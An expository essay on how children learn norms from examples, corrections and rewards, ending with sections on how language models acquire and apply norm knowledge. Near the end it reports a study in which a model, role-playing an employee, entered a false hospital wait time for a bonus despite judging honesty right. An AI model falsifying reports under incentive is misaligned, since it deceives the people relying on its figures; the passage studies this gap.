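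There appears to be no experiment that taught young children the same norm in person and on video and then compared their protests when someone broke it. Children copy actions less well from video, so they might also learn fewer norms from it. However, a child could fail to copy an action and still understand that people are supposed to do it, or copy it perfectly and think it optional. Older children can learn a new rule through a screen. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) taught one to children aged five to eight over a video call, though without a group that learned it in person.

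### How examples can fix a rule's scope

A learner who knows that an act is forbidden still has to work out how far the rule extends. For example, if a teacher objects when a child spills paint, the child may not know whether the rule also covers walking past spilled paint and leaving it there. Adults seldom explain this, and no one lists everything a rule permits. According to Partington and colleagues, parents rarely teach young children moral rules explicitly, and when they do, they mostly say things like "no!" or "don't!"

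Some philosophers and psychologists have concluded that children must be born with certain moral distinctions, such as the one between doing harm and letting it happen. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* that ordinary statistical reasoning can explain such distinctions. In their experiments, summarised in the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), people inferred a rule from examples in which someone's action caused a particular outcome. They applied the rule to other actions that caused similar outcomes, but not to cases in which someone failed to prevent one.

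The explanation uses the *size principle*, which psychologists had already applied to word learning. When several rules fit the examples, a learner should prefer the one that covers the fewest cases, and this preference should grow quickly as examples accumulate. If a rule *h* forbids |*h*| kinds of conduct, each equally likely to appear as an example, the probability of any particular example is 1/|*h*|.

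Suppose a nursery has one of two rules. The narrow rule forbids four ways of making a mess, such as spilling paint, scattering blocks and dropping food. The broad rule also forbids eight ways of leaving a mess that someone else made, twelve in all. A child sees the teacher object three times, to spilling paint, scattering blocks and dropping food.

- If the narrow rule is in force, the probability of these three examples is 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 64.
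- If the broad rule is in force, it is 1/12 × 1/12 × 1/12, or 1 in 1,728.
- The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by (12/4)³, or 27 to 1.

Both rules forbid everything the child saw. But under the broad rule, two thirds of the teacher's objections should concern messes that someone left, so at least one of the first three very likely would. None did, so the child can learn, without being told, that leaving a mess is probably allowed.

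The answer also depends on what the learner believed beforehand. If the learner thought both rules equally likely, the probability of the narrow one is now 27/28, or about 96%. If the learner thought the broad rule nine times as likely, the odds are now only 3 to 1 in favour of the narrow rule. A single objection to a child who left a mess would settle the matter in favour of the broad rule, since the narrow rule doesn't forbid leaving a mess.

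Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that people who had seen just one violation already assumed that the rule forbade causing the outcome but not allowing it. The size principle alone does not explain this result, since one violation in the nursery example gives odds of only 3 to 1 in favor of the narrow rule. Prior belief helps to explain it. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have learned from experience that most rules concern what someone does, and so expect the next rule to be similar. If that experience made the narrow rule nine times as likely as the broad one from the start, one violation would bring the odds to 27 to 1. A learner with no such expectation would need three violations to reach the same odds.

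#### When examples are not a random sample

The calculation assumes that the examples are drawn independently and at random from the behavior the rule forbids. If the teacher objects three times in one morning to the same child scattering the same blocks, the three objections provide little more evidence about the rule than one would.

A more serious problem arises when some violations are easier to notice than others. Suppose the broad rule is in force, but the teacher usually sees children making messes and seldom sees them walking past one, so nine in ten objections concern making a mess. Three such objections in a row then favour the narrow rule by only (1/0.9)³, or about 1.4 to 1. If the teacher never notices children who walk past a mess, the examples provide no evidence either way. A learner who wrongly assumes the examples are a random sample will still be 96% confident that walking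 past a mess is allowed.

This could easily happen with real norms, because failing to help is often less visible than doing harm. To avoid the mistake, a learner has to consider why it saw these examples and not others. Young children can do this in simple cases. Partington and colleagues describe experiments in which three- and four-year-olds saw someone take blue flowers from a box that contained mostly red circles. The children inferred that the person liked blue flowers, since a random handful would have been mostly circles.

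#### Learning whom a rule applies to

Many rules apply only to some people. For example, only a cashier may take money from the till. Colin Turnbull reported that the Mbuti, a people of central Africa, thought it wrong to steal from one another but acceptable to steal from villagers. Some psychologists attribute such limits to a bias towards thinking in terms of groups, which leads children to automatically expect each group to have its own rules. Partington and colleagues tested whether the size principle could produce the same limits.

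In one experiment, 480 adults saw an island with about 100 inhabitants, usually from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore something such as a ribbon. Participants then watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers from one group were each said to be breaking a rule. They had to decide whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group, or a visitor to the island, would be breaking it too. If all four offenders come from a small minority, a rule for everyone looks unlikely, because under such a rule some offenders would probably come from the majority. Four offenders from a large majority would be unsurprising even if the rule applied to everyone.

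| Offenders' group, as a share of the island | Odds for a group-only rule by the size principle | Adults who applied the rule only to that group | Adults who applied it to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | 54% | 24% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 45% | 37% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 43% | 44% |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 19% | 71% |

The odds come from the same calculation as before. For example, on an island where 7 Glerks and 28 Hibbles wear ribbons, seeing four Glerk offenders gives odds of (35/7)⁴, or 625, to 1 in favour of a Glerk-only rule. The percentages exclude the roughly one in eight responses that fitted none of the possible patterns.

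The adults' answers moved in the predicted direction but much less than the odds did. Partington and colleagues found that both adults and children favoured rules that apply to everyone more than an unbiased statistical learner would. People may expect most rules to be general. They may also have doubted that the four offenders were a random sample, because the video's maker had chosen them. In that case, it would be reasonable to respond less strongly to the numbers.

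In a similar task with 120 children, seven- and eight-year-olds took the size of the group into account, while five- and six-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everyone, whichever group the offenders came from. So the size principle describes what people can do by about age seven, but it is not yet a good account of how younger children learn whom a rule covers.

Younger children don't always apply rules to everyone, however. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) found that three-year-olds enforced a game's rules only on members of their own group, but enforced moral norms on outsiders as well. Those children belonged to one of the groups, whereas the islanders were all strangers. A three-year-old may know how their own group plays a game but be unable to work out, from a few examples, how two unfamiliar groups differ.

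### Rules that nobody made

The size principle helps learners choose between possible rules once they know that some rule exists. On the island, a voice said of each offender, "This is against the rule." A child who sees an adult do something new gets no such label, and can't use the size principle to work out whether the adult was following a rule, a habit or a whim. Three-year-olds seem to assume it was a rule.

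The assumption is often useful, because adults leave most norms unstated and a child who waited for an explanation would learn few of them. But in the experiments with a single act, the children enforced norms that did not exist. After seeing an adult use an object in one way, they treated another way as wrong, even though it would have worked just as well. Similarly, a child who has always seen their father cut toast into triangles might object when a visitor cuts it into squares.

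A child can unlearn an invented rule by seeing people ignore it and noticing that nobody minds. This may take a while if everyone the child knows happens to do things the same way. A learner that can only watch has to wait for a counterexample, but a child who objects to the squares may hear straight away that either shape is fine.

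## How reactions to a child's own conduct teach norms

When a toddler tips a cup of water onto the floor and his mother says "No, someone will slip!", he learns that what he did broke a rule. Her words also give a reason for the rule. If he does it again, her response gives him a clue to how much the rule matters, depending on whether she gives way. A child who saw a sibling tip the cup and heard the same words could learn much of this, but would have to guess whether the rule applied to him too.

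Dahl (2016) argues in *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions* that toddlers depend especially on other people's reactions to learn that hitting is wrong, because hitting hurts someone else rather than the toddler. A toddler who falls off a couch, by contrast, has a reason to be careful next time even if no one comments.

### Moral, conventional and prudential rules

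The psychologist Elliot Turiel proposed that children form separate concepts for different kinds of rule. Moral rules concern harm, fairness and trust. Conventional rules, such as table manners and forms of address, keep a group's life orderly. Later researchers also distinguish prudential rules, which protect the person who follows them (e.g. a rule that keeps a toddler away from the stairs), and pragmatic rules, which prevent mess and inconvenience.

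To tell the first two apart, we can ask whether an act would still be wrong if no rule forbade it. Hitting would be, but calling a teacher by their first name would not. Dahl cites work by Judith Smetana and others in which children of three or four already thought that the ban on harming others applied everywhere and that people could not cancel it by agreement.

Earlier theorists had not separated moral rules from conventions in this way. *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children* (Nucci and Turiel, 1976) explains that Émile Durkheim equated morality with respect for a society's rules, while Lawrence Kohlberg saw convention as an inadequate form of morality. If Turiel is right, children need information to tell the two kinds of rules apart, and other people's reactions are one possible source.

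### Reactions in preschools

Nucci and Turiel observed three- to five-year-olds in two 90-minute sessions at each of ten preschools around Santa Cruz, California. Their preliminary report covers four of the schools and describes 48 moral breaches, in which a child suffered an injury, a loss or a broken promise, and 50 conventional ones, such as bad manners or skipping rope indoors.

Other children, nearly always the victims, responded to 82.5% of the moral breaches. Two thirds of these responses were emotional, with angry commands or crying, and a third were physical, such as hitting back. Adults responded to 37.5% of the moral breaches, mostly by talking about the victim's loss or feelings, or by encouraging the victim to do so. An adult was the only person to respond to 46 of the 50 conventional breaches. Adults gave a command or request in 71% of cases and stated the rule in 24%, but seldom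 explained what the rule was for.

The results of the full study, Nucci and Turiel's *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Preschool Children* (1978), partly differed from the early ones. Adults still initiated almost all the responses to conventional breaches, but adults and children responded equally often to moral ones. The early percentages for moral breaches may not have been typical, because they came from only three schools. Nucci and Turiel had left out a Montessori school whose teachers had not responded to any moral breaches.

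The researchers also interviewed children who had seen the same incidents. They counted a child as seeing an act as moral if the child said it would be wrong even without a rule against it. The children's views matched the researchers' own classification in 83% of cases.

In the preliminary report, adults reacted to moral and conventional breaches with almost the same average intensity (1.42 and 1.45), so the strength of a reaction would not have helped the children tell the two apart. One teacher told a boy who had drawn on something with a crayon that this was "ridiculous" and that he would have to scrub it clean after school. A child who judged rules by how angry adults became might conclude that drawing in the wrong place was as bad as hitting.

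### How mothers correct one- and two-year-olds

Dahl instead studied how firmly mothers insist on a rule, for example by holding the child back or refusing to compromise rather than distracting or comforting the child. Observers filmed 26 American families at home for two and a half hours when a child was 14 months old, and revisited most of them at 19 and 24 months. Over 72 visits, mothers intervened in about ten breaches an hour, but only about two breaches every three hours involved harm to a person or pet.

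| What mothers and toddlers did | Harm to others | Danger to the toddler | Mess or inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of situations | 120 | 699 | 1,042 |
| Toddler had already completed the act | 33% | 7% | 10% |
| Mother's commands that were direct ("Don't hit") | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Mother tried to distract the toddler | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Mother softened her response when the toddler was upset | 8% | 41% | 51% |
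| Mother compromised or gave in | 2.5% | 7% | 10% |
| Toddler complied immediately | 59% | 42% | 46% |

Mothers compromised or gave in on only three of the 120 occasions when a toddler hurt someone. The danger involved doesn't explain this firmness, because the possible injuries were worse when toddlers put themselves at risk. Part of the explanation may be that a mother can put a gate across the stairs to prevent a fall but has no similar way to keep a toddler from hurting a sibling.

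Mothers gave reasons in 41% of situations, about equally often for each kind of breach, and the reasons fitted the breach. They mentioned harm to others in 63% of their explanations of why a toddler shouldn't hurt someone, and harm to the toddler in 44% of their explanations of prudential rules. Even a toddler who didn't understand the words could notice that his mother sometimes gave in about climbing or spilling but hardly ever about biting.

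Toddlers complied more readily when they had hurt someone, even when their mothers had not used physical force. They may have recognised which rules their mothers took most seriously, but they may also have found it easier to stop hitting than to give up an interesting object. Dahl had too few families to test whether toddlers learn to distinguish between kinds of breaches sooner when their mothers' reactions to them differ more.

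The sample also limits what the frequencies show. Most of the parents had a college degree, and every toddler had an older sibling to play with or shove. Observers recorded only acts that drew a reaction from the mother, so the figures don't show how often a shove went uncorrected. Parenting customs also differ across cultures. Dahl mentions a study of Inuit families who rarely corrected very young children explicitly. Durham University's *How parents shape helpfulness in babies across cultures* (2026) reports that mothers in Uganda encouraged babies to help mainly by giving firm, direct instructions, while mothers in the United Kingdom more often explained or offered choices.

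### Keeping a rule without supervision

A toddler who leaves a forbidden toy alone while his mother is watching may grab it when she leaves. Psychologists call it *internalisation* when a child comes to treat a rule as his own and follows it without supervision. The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska distinguishes two kinds of obedience that may look alike at the time. In committed compliance, the child eagerly takes up the parent's aim, while in situational compliance he cooperates without that commitment.

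*The development of self-regulation in the first four years of life* (Kochanska et al., 2001) followed 108 children from 14 to 45 months. Mothers asked their children to keep at a tedious task or to hold back from something they wanted, and the researchers observed whether the children followed their mothers' rules when alone. Only committed compliance, in which a child obeys willingly and without reminders, was associated with following the rules when alone. The association remained after controlling for how forcefully each mother used her authority.

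Even when a child behaves well alone, the motive is uncertain. *Adultcentrism in the moral instruction of Di Zi Gui*, a 2026 paper about a traditional Chinese text on children's conduct, uses self-determination theory to distinguish three motives. A child may obey to avoid punishment, to avoid feeling ashamed, or because he understands the point of the rule. A child who would feel ashamed to touch a forbidden toy might leave it alone just as reliably as one who understood the reason for the rule.

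The psychologist Martin Hoffman drew a related contrast between ways of correcting children. With *power assertion*, a parent uses force, makes threats or takes away privileges. With *induction*, the parent explains how the act affected someone else, as in "You pushed him and now he's crying". Hoffman argued that some pressure makes a child pay attention, but too much makes him so frightened or angry that he doesn't take in the reason. A child who takes it in may later remember the reason but forget who gave it, and so come to think of it as his own. Parents often combine the two methods, as when a mother holds a toddler's arm while explaining that biting hurts.

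### Does the correction cause the good behaviour?

Most of the evidence about families is correlational, although the observations can be detailed. In *Multifinality in pathways from early ecological adversity to children's future self-regulation*, for instance, parents had to keep their 16-month-olds away from attractive toys, make them wait for a snack when hungry, and get them to tidy up. Observers rated the parents' behaviour every 20 or 30 seconds, from no control through gentle guidance to forceful or harsh control.

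*Children's representations of parents account for multifinality in outcomes of parental control* reports that children whose mothers used more power assertion broke more of their mothers' prohibitions, followed rules less well and were less responsive to their mothers. Fathers' power assertion was associated with only one of the three outcomes studied, breaking the father's own prohibitions.

Harsh parenting may make a child defiant, but the child's defiance can also exhaust a parent's patience. A child's temperament might affect both how he obeys and how he behaves when alone. Kochanska and Coy found that fearful children and those with better self-control showed more committed compliance, mainly when they had to resist something attractive. Age could matter too. *From compliance to self-regulation*, which used data on 1,364 children, describes a progression from situational to committed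 compliance, so eagerly compliant toddlers may just be ahead in developing self-control.

Long-term studies can at least establish whether compliance came before internalisation. Kochanska and Aksan's *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience* found that committed compliance in toddlers predicted internalisation at preschool age, whereas situational compliance did not. Later conduct can't have caused the earlier compliance, but a stable temperament could have caused both. Kochanska's *Committed compliance, moral self, and internalization* (2002) tested whether committed compliance promotes internalisation by leading children to see themselves as good. Data from 74 children supported this explanation only for boys.

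Researchers cannot ethically assign parents at random to years of harsh discipline, but they can run short experiments on punishment with adults. In *Punish and Voice*, people decided whether to contribute to a shared fund, and punishment increased cooperation more when it came with a message stating the norm. This supports part of Hoffman's argument, though adults already understand fairness and need only a reminder of it.

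### Rewards that reduce helping

Material reward is one kind of reaction that has been studied experimentally in young children. In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, Warneken and Tomasello (2008) had an experimenter drop things such as a pen, as if by accident, and try to reach them without success. They randomly assigned toddlers to receive one of three responses when they helped. Some were told, "For this, you get a cube," and given a cube that worked an attractive musical machine. Others received thanks and praise, and the rest got no response.

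Once a child had helped five times, the rewards and praise stopped. The experimenter then dropped things nine more times while the child had an appealing toy to play with in the opposite corner. Children who had received no response helped on 89% of these occasions, and those who had received praise helped on 81%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Those who had received cubes helped on only 53%.

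Warneken and Tomasello explain this as an *overjustification effect*. In their account, the children at first helped for its own sake, but the cubes led them to see helping as a way to earn something, and they lost interest when the cubes stopped. But each group had only 12 children, all of whom had been willing to help repeatedly. Warneken and Tomasello note that a reward might benefit a child who is not much inclined to help at first.

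*Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds* (Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello, 2016) later tested the same idea with sharing, in two studies with a total of 96 children. In the first study, a child and a puppet worked together to obtain marbles, but the child received three and the puppet only one. Depending on the child's group, the puppet responded to sharing with a small gift, praise or nothing special. Children who had received gifts shared less afterwards. When the children later had six stickers to divide, five of the 16 in the gift group kept them all, compared with one of the 16 in the praise group and none in the third group.

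These children may have been annoyed with the puppet, which still had plenty of gifts but refused to hand out more. In the second study, the experimenter responded to the sharing instead, and Ulber and colleagues concluded that retaliation against the puppet did not explain the effect.

A looser replication, Zapata Ramírez's (2024) undergraduate thesis *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, found no such effect. It tested 51 four-year-olds in Medellín, Colombia, using toy banknotes as rewards. All 18 rewarded children later helped every time, but so did 28 of the 30 others who reached the final phase, which left almost no room to detect a difference. The children were also much older than Warneken and Tomasello's, and they received the banknote only after helping, whereas the experimenter in the earlier study held out the cube while still reaching for the pen.

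Rewards can encourage helping while they are on offer. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* cites an earlier study in which more four- and five-year-olds helped after adults promised them something for it. That study measured helping while a reward was on offer, so its result is compatible with the finding about helping after rewards had stopped.

The toddlers' original motive may not have been innate. *Intrinsic Altruism or Social Motivation* points out that adults encourage children to join in shared activities from infancy, so children may help because they enjoy doing things with adults. If so, the cubes may have replaced a motive that earlier social feedback had helped create.

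### Learning from punishment in a simulation

In a simulation, researchers can decide exactly who punishes what. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained simple programs, called agents, to gather berries in a two-dimensional world. Eight agents played at a time, and each learned by trial and error to earn as many points as possible. A berry was worth four points. One kind was poisonous, but the poison took effect only 100 steps later, when it cut the value of every further berry to one point.

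The delay creates the same credit assignment problem described earlier for a child who hears "what?". By the time the points fall, the agent has eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one caused the loss. The agents could also punish one another with a beam that took 35 points from the target. The researchers compared three sets of rules.

- With no rules, punishing always cost the punisher 20 points.
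- With one rule, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour in the eyes of the others, and any agent that punished it earned 15 points.
- With two rules, the same happened to an agent that ate a certain harmless berry.

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. When a rule prohibited eating it, punishment could follow soon after the offence, and the agents did learn. Groups that also had a rule against something harmless scored higher in the middle of training than groups with only the first rule, even though each justified punishment lowered the group's total score by 20 points. The difference was statistically significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten periods.

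The extra rule helped because it gave the agents more practice at punishing. Forbidding two berries meant more offenders early on, and catching an offender takes the same skill whichever berry it has eaten. As the agents improved, they punished offenders more quickly and reliably, which made both rules easier to learn. Köster and colleagues checked this by placing single agents in an empty room. Agents trained with both rules were quicker to punish an offender and more inclined to avoid the poisonous berry than those trained with one.

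The simulation shows that an arbitrary rule can help a group learn a useful one, but it doesn't show that this happens in families or schools. The researchers chose the rules, made offenders visible and rewarded agents for punishing them, so the results don't explain where norms come from or why people enforce them. The agents received only numerical feedback, with no reasons. They learned to avoid both forbidden berries and had no way to find out that only one was harmful.

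### Do reactions install norms or inform the child?

According to *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, infants and young children learn to comply with norms largely through reinforcement. A child who gets a hug for handing over a toy gives more readily next time because of it. Children can also learn by seeing another child get a hug for giving away a toy.

Turiel and Nucci hold that children construct moral judgments by thinking about how acts affect people. A boy who grabs a toy sees the other child cry, and the crying shows him what is wrong with grabbing. On this view, feedback is evidence for a child who is already trying to understand the situation, and an adult's scolding mostly repeats what the victim's reaction has made obvious.

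Dahl describes an experiment by Mahesh Srinivasan and others that supports this view. Preschoolers saw someone perform an unfamiliar action that either hurt a puppet or made a box produce a sound. An adult forbade the action in both cases. Children who saw the puppet hurt treated the action as morally wrong, while the others treated it as a breach of convention or as no breach at all. The prohibition therefore can't explain the difference.

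The experiment, presented as a conference poster, does not rule out an effect of earlier feedback. By the time children reach preschool age, many parents have told them hundreds of times, and especially firmly, that hitting hurts. Those corrections could have taught the children to take any painful act seriously. Research in communities where adults rarely correct small children could help separate the two explanations. If children there still judged harmful acts wrong regardless of the rules, parents' corrections would seem less important.

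Even on Turiel's account, children need more help learning conventions than learning about harm. A child who bites someone can see the result, but nothing about skipping rope shows that it is allowed in the yard and not indoors. Someone has to tell the child the rule, or the child has to notice where other children skip.

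## What language models learn about norms from ordinary text

A school handbook may state that skipping rope is allowed only in the yard, and a teacher may complain online about a pupil who skipped indoors. A language model can learn the rule from texts like these, even though nobody has ever reacted to anything it did.

### How prediction teaches norms

A language model training on the sentence "Tom answered his phone during the funeral, and his aunt glared" might at first give "smiled" a 6% probability of being the last word and "glared" 2%. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual word, here −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. If training raises the probability of "glared" to 20%, the penalty falls to about 1.6.

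The model could predict the sentence by memorising it, but that wouldn't help with another text in which someone laughs at a funeral, or answers a phone at a bus stop and nobody minds. There are far too many combinations of act and situation to memorise. A model predicts better if it represents something like how disrespectful an act is in its setting, and therefore what the people in the text approve of. It doesn't have to approve of the same things, since the same training also improves its predictions about a gang whose members admire theft.

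The model also gets other people's feedback passively, from complaints in which people object to an act and apologies in which they add what they should have done instead. This record is selective, because people write about the wedding guest who insulted the bride but seldom about the hundred who behaved well. When an act goes unmentioned, the model can't easily tell whether it is forbidden, allowed or too ordinary to discuss. A child has the same difficulty when a teacher notices only some offences.

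Researchers can check what a model has learned by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a distinction from the model's internal numbers. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports probes of OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, at 37 points early in its pretraining. The probes could detect a moral difference that depended on a single loaded word after about 1,000 training steps, and one that depended on how several words combined, as with the phone and the funeral, after about 5,000. By the end of pretraining, a probe trained on three kinds of these harder sentences was right about 85% of the time on a fourth kind. A classifier given only a list of each sentence's words was right 60% of the time, so the model had learned more than a list of bad words. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026), which also followed OLMo-2 1B, found that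 the arrangement of its moral concepts took shape within 5,000 steps, while the probes' accuracy kept rising.

A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) also altered the models' internal numbers to strengthen or weaken concepts such as care and loyalty. They tested 14 models, seven of them base models. In 68 of 70 cases, the models' answers to a moral questionnaire shifted steadily in the expected direction. In all seven base models, the concepts were already distinguishable from ordinary social convention, though in some cases only weakly.

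### How much text it takes

According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while large models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. That is between 100 billion and a trillion words. Even a small model, OLMo-2 1B, had processed about 2.2 trillion tokens by the end of pretraining.

A model's success shows that some learner can learn about norms from text without receiving any replies. It doesn't show that a child could do the same with a thousandth of the words, or that feedback explains why children need so few, since they can also see what people are talking about. Part of the gap in the number of words needed may come from inefficient training, because the best entries in the BabyLM competition, which limited the amount of training text, outperformed models trained on trillions of words. However, those tests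 measured language ability, not knowledge of norms.

Children also get frequent corrections in response to their own actions, which pretraining does not provide. The American mothers in Dahl's study intervened about ten times an hour. If that rate held for ten hours a day, a toddler would get more than 36,000 corrections a year.

### Predicting the average American

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, tested how well finished assistants know everyday norms. They combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing or reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a bus ride, to make 555 scenarios. There were also 555 raters, all American. Each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), so every scenario received about 40 ratings. The researchers then asked GPT-4.5,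 an OpenAI model since retired, to estimate the average rating for each scenario.

GPT-4.5's estimates differed from the group average by a mean of 0.68 points, less than those of any of the 555 participants. The model had the advantage of using decimals, but it still beat 553 participants when the researchers rounded its estimates to whole numbers. On the same whole-number comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%.

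The table shows some of the largest errors. A minus sign means that the model thought the behaviour less appropriate than people did.

| Scenario | Average human rating | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
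| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that three of the models took "reading in church" to mean private reading during a service, while people thought of reading hymns and scripture. Films and novels may make kissing in a cinema seem more acceptable than it is to others in the audience. The word "mumbling" usually has negative connotations, even though mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema.

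The other models did not share GPT-4.5's worst error, but the models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60. Some correlation is inevitable because the researchers compared every model with the same human averages, which are themselves slightly off. However, the typical standard error of those averages, 0.32 points, would produce correlations of only about 0.1, so most of the correlation probably comes from the models.

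#### Did the models and the people do the same task?

Strimling and colleagues conclude that this kind of knowledge can emerge from "statistical learning over linguistic data alone". One problem is that they asked the models to predict an average but asked people for their own opinions. If four people rate an act 3, 5, 7 and 9, the average is 6, which none of them gave. Someone who predicts 6 is closer to the average than any of the four, even if those four know just as well what the others think.

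The researchers argue that people rating appropriateness are mostly reporting a shared standard, which makes their task comparable to the models'. Their group later tested this more directly by asking 320 people to estimate the average rating, as the models did. According to *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, six models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even when asked about the population as a whole.

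People made different errors, so combining their estimates cancelled many of the errors out. Combining several models helped little because their errors were alike. One explanation is that training has already averaged many people's judgments. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* discusses the idea that models are a "distilled form of crowdsourcing", since so many people wrote their training text. On this view, a model can be closer to the average than any individual without understanding social situations better than people do.

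### Base models and their assistant versions

The other problem is that developers had already trained all these models as assistants, using example answers and human judgments. The results therefore don't show what the models learned from ordinary text and what they learned later. To distinguish the two, researchers need to compare a base model with its assistant version.

Base models look worse when they are simply asked questions. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) asked four base models to judge claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" as true or false. The smaller Llama model did barely better than chance, and the assistant versions of the two Llama models scored about 8 percentage points higher than the base versions.

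A base model may have learned a norm without being good at answering questions about it. Alizadeh and colleagues therefore used a method that starts with a few random true-or-false labels and keeps revising them, searching for a set that is consistent and in which the base model can predict each label from the others. With no human labels, all four base models reached at least 81% accuracy, higher than the assistant versions achieved when asked directly. On a separate set of everyday moral judgments, the smallest Llama model improved from 65% to 86%.

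This is good evidence that pretraining supplies much of the knowledge and that assistant training makes it easier to access. However, the percentages may be somewhat inflated, because both sets of questions come from public collections and some of the answers could have been in the pretraining text.

#### What assistant training changes

Assistant training can also change the judgments themselves. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that when advising on moral dilemmas, models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most models were also biased towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and traced these biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

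Assistant training shifts different models in different directions. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, had models choose between a local norm and a personal preference, such as waiting for the host at an Indian meal or starting while the food is hot. The assistant versions of Llama and Qwen allowed the preference more often than their base models did, while those of Mistral and DeepSeek followed the norm more often. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) examined which values models favour when a person's roles conflict. In family conflicts, benevolence accounted for 37% of the OLMo-2 base model's choices, 64% after demonstration fine-tuning and 83% in the finished assistant. The base model leaned more towards conformity.

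Assistant training may also make a model worse at predicting what people actually do. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 pairs of base and assistant models predicted 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But in one-round games, the assistant model was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model.

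Shapira and colleagues explain that assistant training teaches models to predict behaviour that people endorse, whereas people in long games bluff and retaliate. This resembles the difference between injunctive and descriptive norms. But in the one-round games, the assistants' predictions were closer to the *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which few people would call a social norm. The study therefore shows that assistant models are worse at predicting how people respond to one another over time, but it shows less clearly that they have moved towards what society approves of.

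#### Acting against one's own judgment

These results all concern norm knowledge, as shown in models' predictions and judgments. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether models act on their judgments in *Principled Under Pressure*. In one scenario, an employee, Dana, must report a hospital's average emergency-room wait. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a figure under 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. When asked what Dana should do, OLMo-3 7B consistently chose the honest figure, but when told that it was Dana, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

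In the scenarios that passed the study's checks, the model took the action it had judged to be wrong about one time in five. The youngest children in the sticker experiment showed a similar gap between judgment and action. The model could reason before judging but had to act by giving a single letter, and it broke the norm less often when it first reasoned about the stakes. This difference in format can't explain the whole gap, though, because the model also acted against its judgment less often when Reblitz-Richardson kept the format but removed the temptation.

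The most informative comparison was between two assistants built from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Meta's version showed the gap between judgment and action, but Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 trained differently, showed no detectable gap. Because both learned from the same pretraining text, the difference must come from what their developers did afterwards.

### Norms outside the United States

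A model that predicts American norms well might know much less about other societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with ratings of 150 scenarios from 25,422 people in 90 societies.

On average, the models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the human ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. For a typical scenario, the correlation between their estimates and the survey ratings was between 0.23 and 0.33, and even 0.33 accounts for only about 11% of the variation.

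A model that has learned a single worldwide standard can still seem well informed in any one country. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) reports that the similarities between the surveyed societies were much greater than the differences. The model would therefore get most everyday judgments roughly right everywhere but miss local differences.

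The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences that involve vulgarity. This fits the way models learn norms from text, because people may never write down a rule that everyone in their society takes for granted. The explanation is tentative because the survey covered only 15 behaviours.

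Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia in either English or Arabic, even though people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. For the fourth, the US estimates were second closest.

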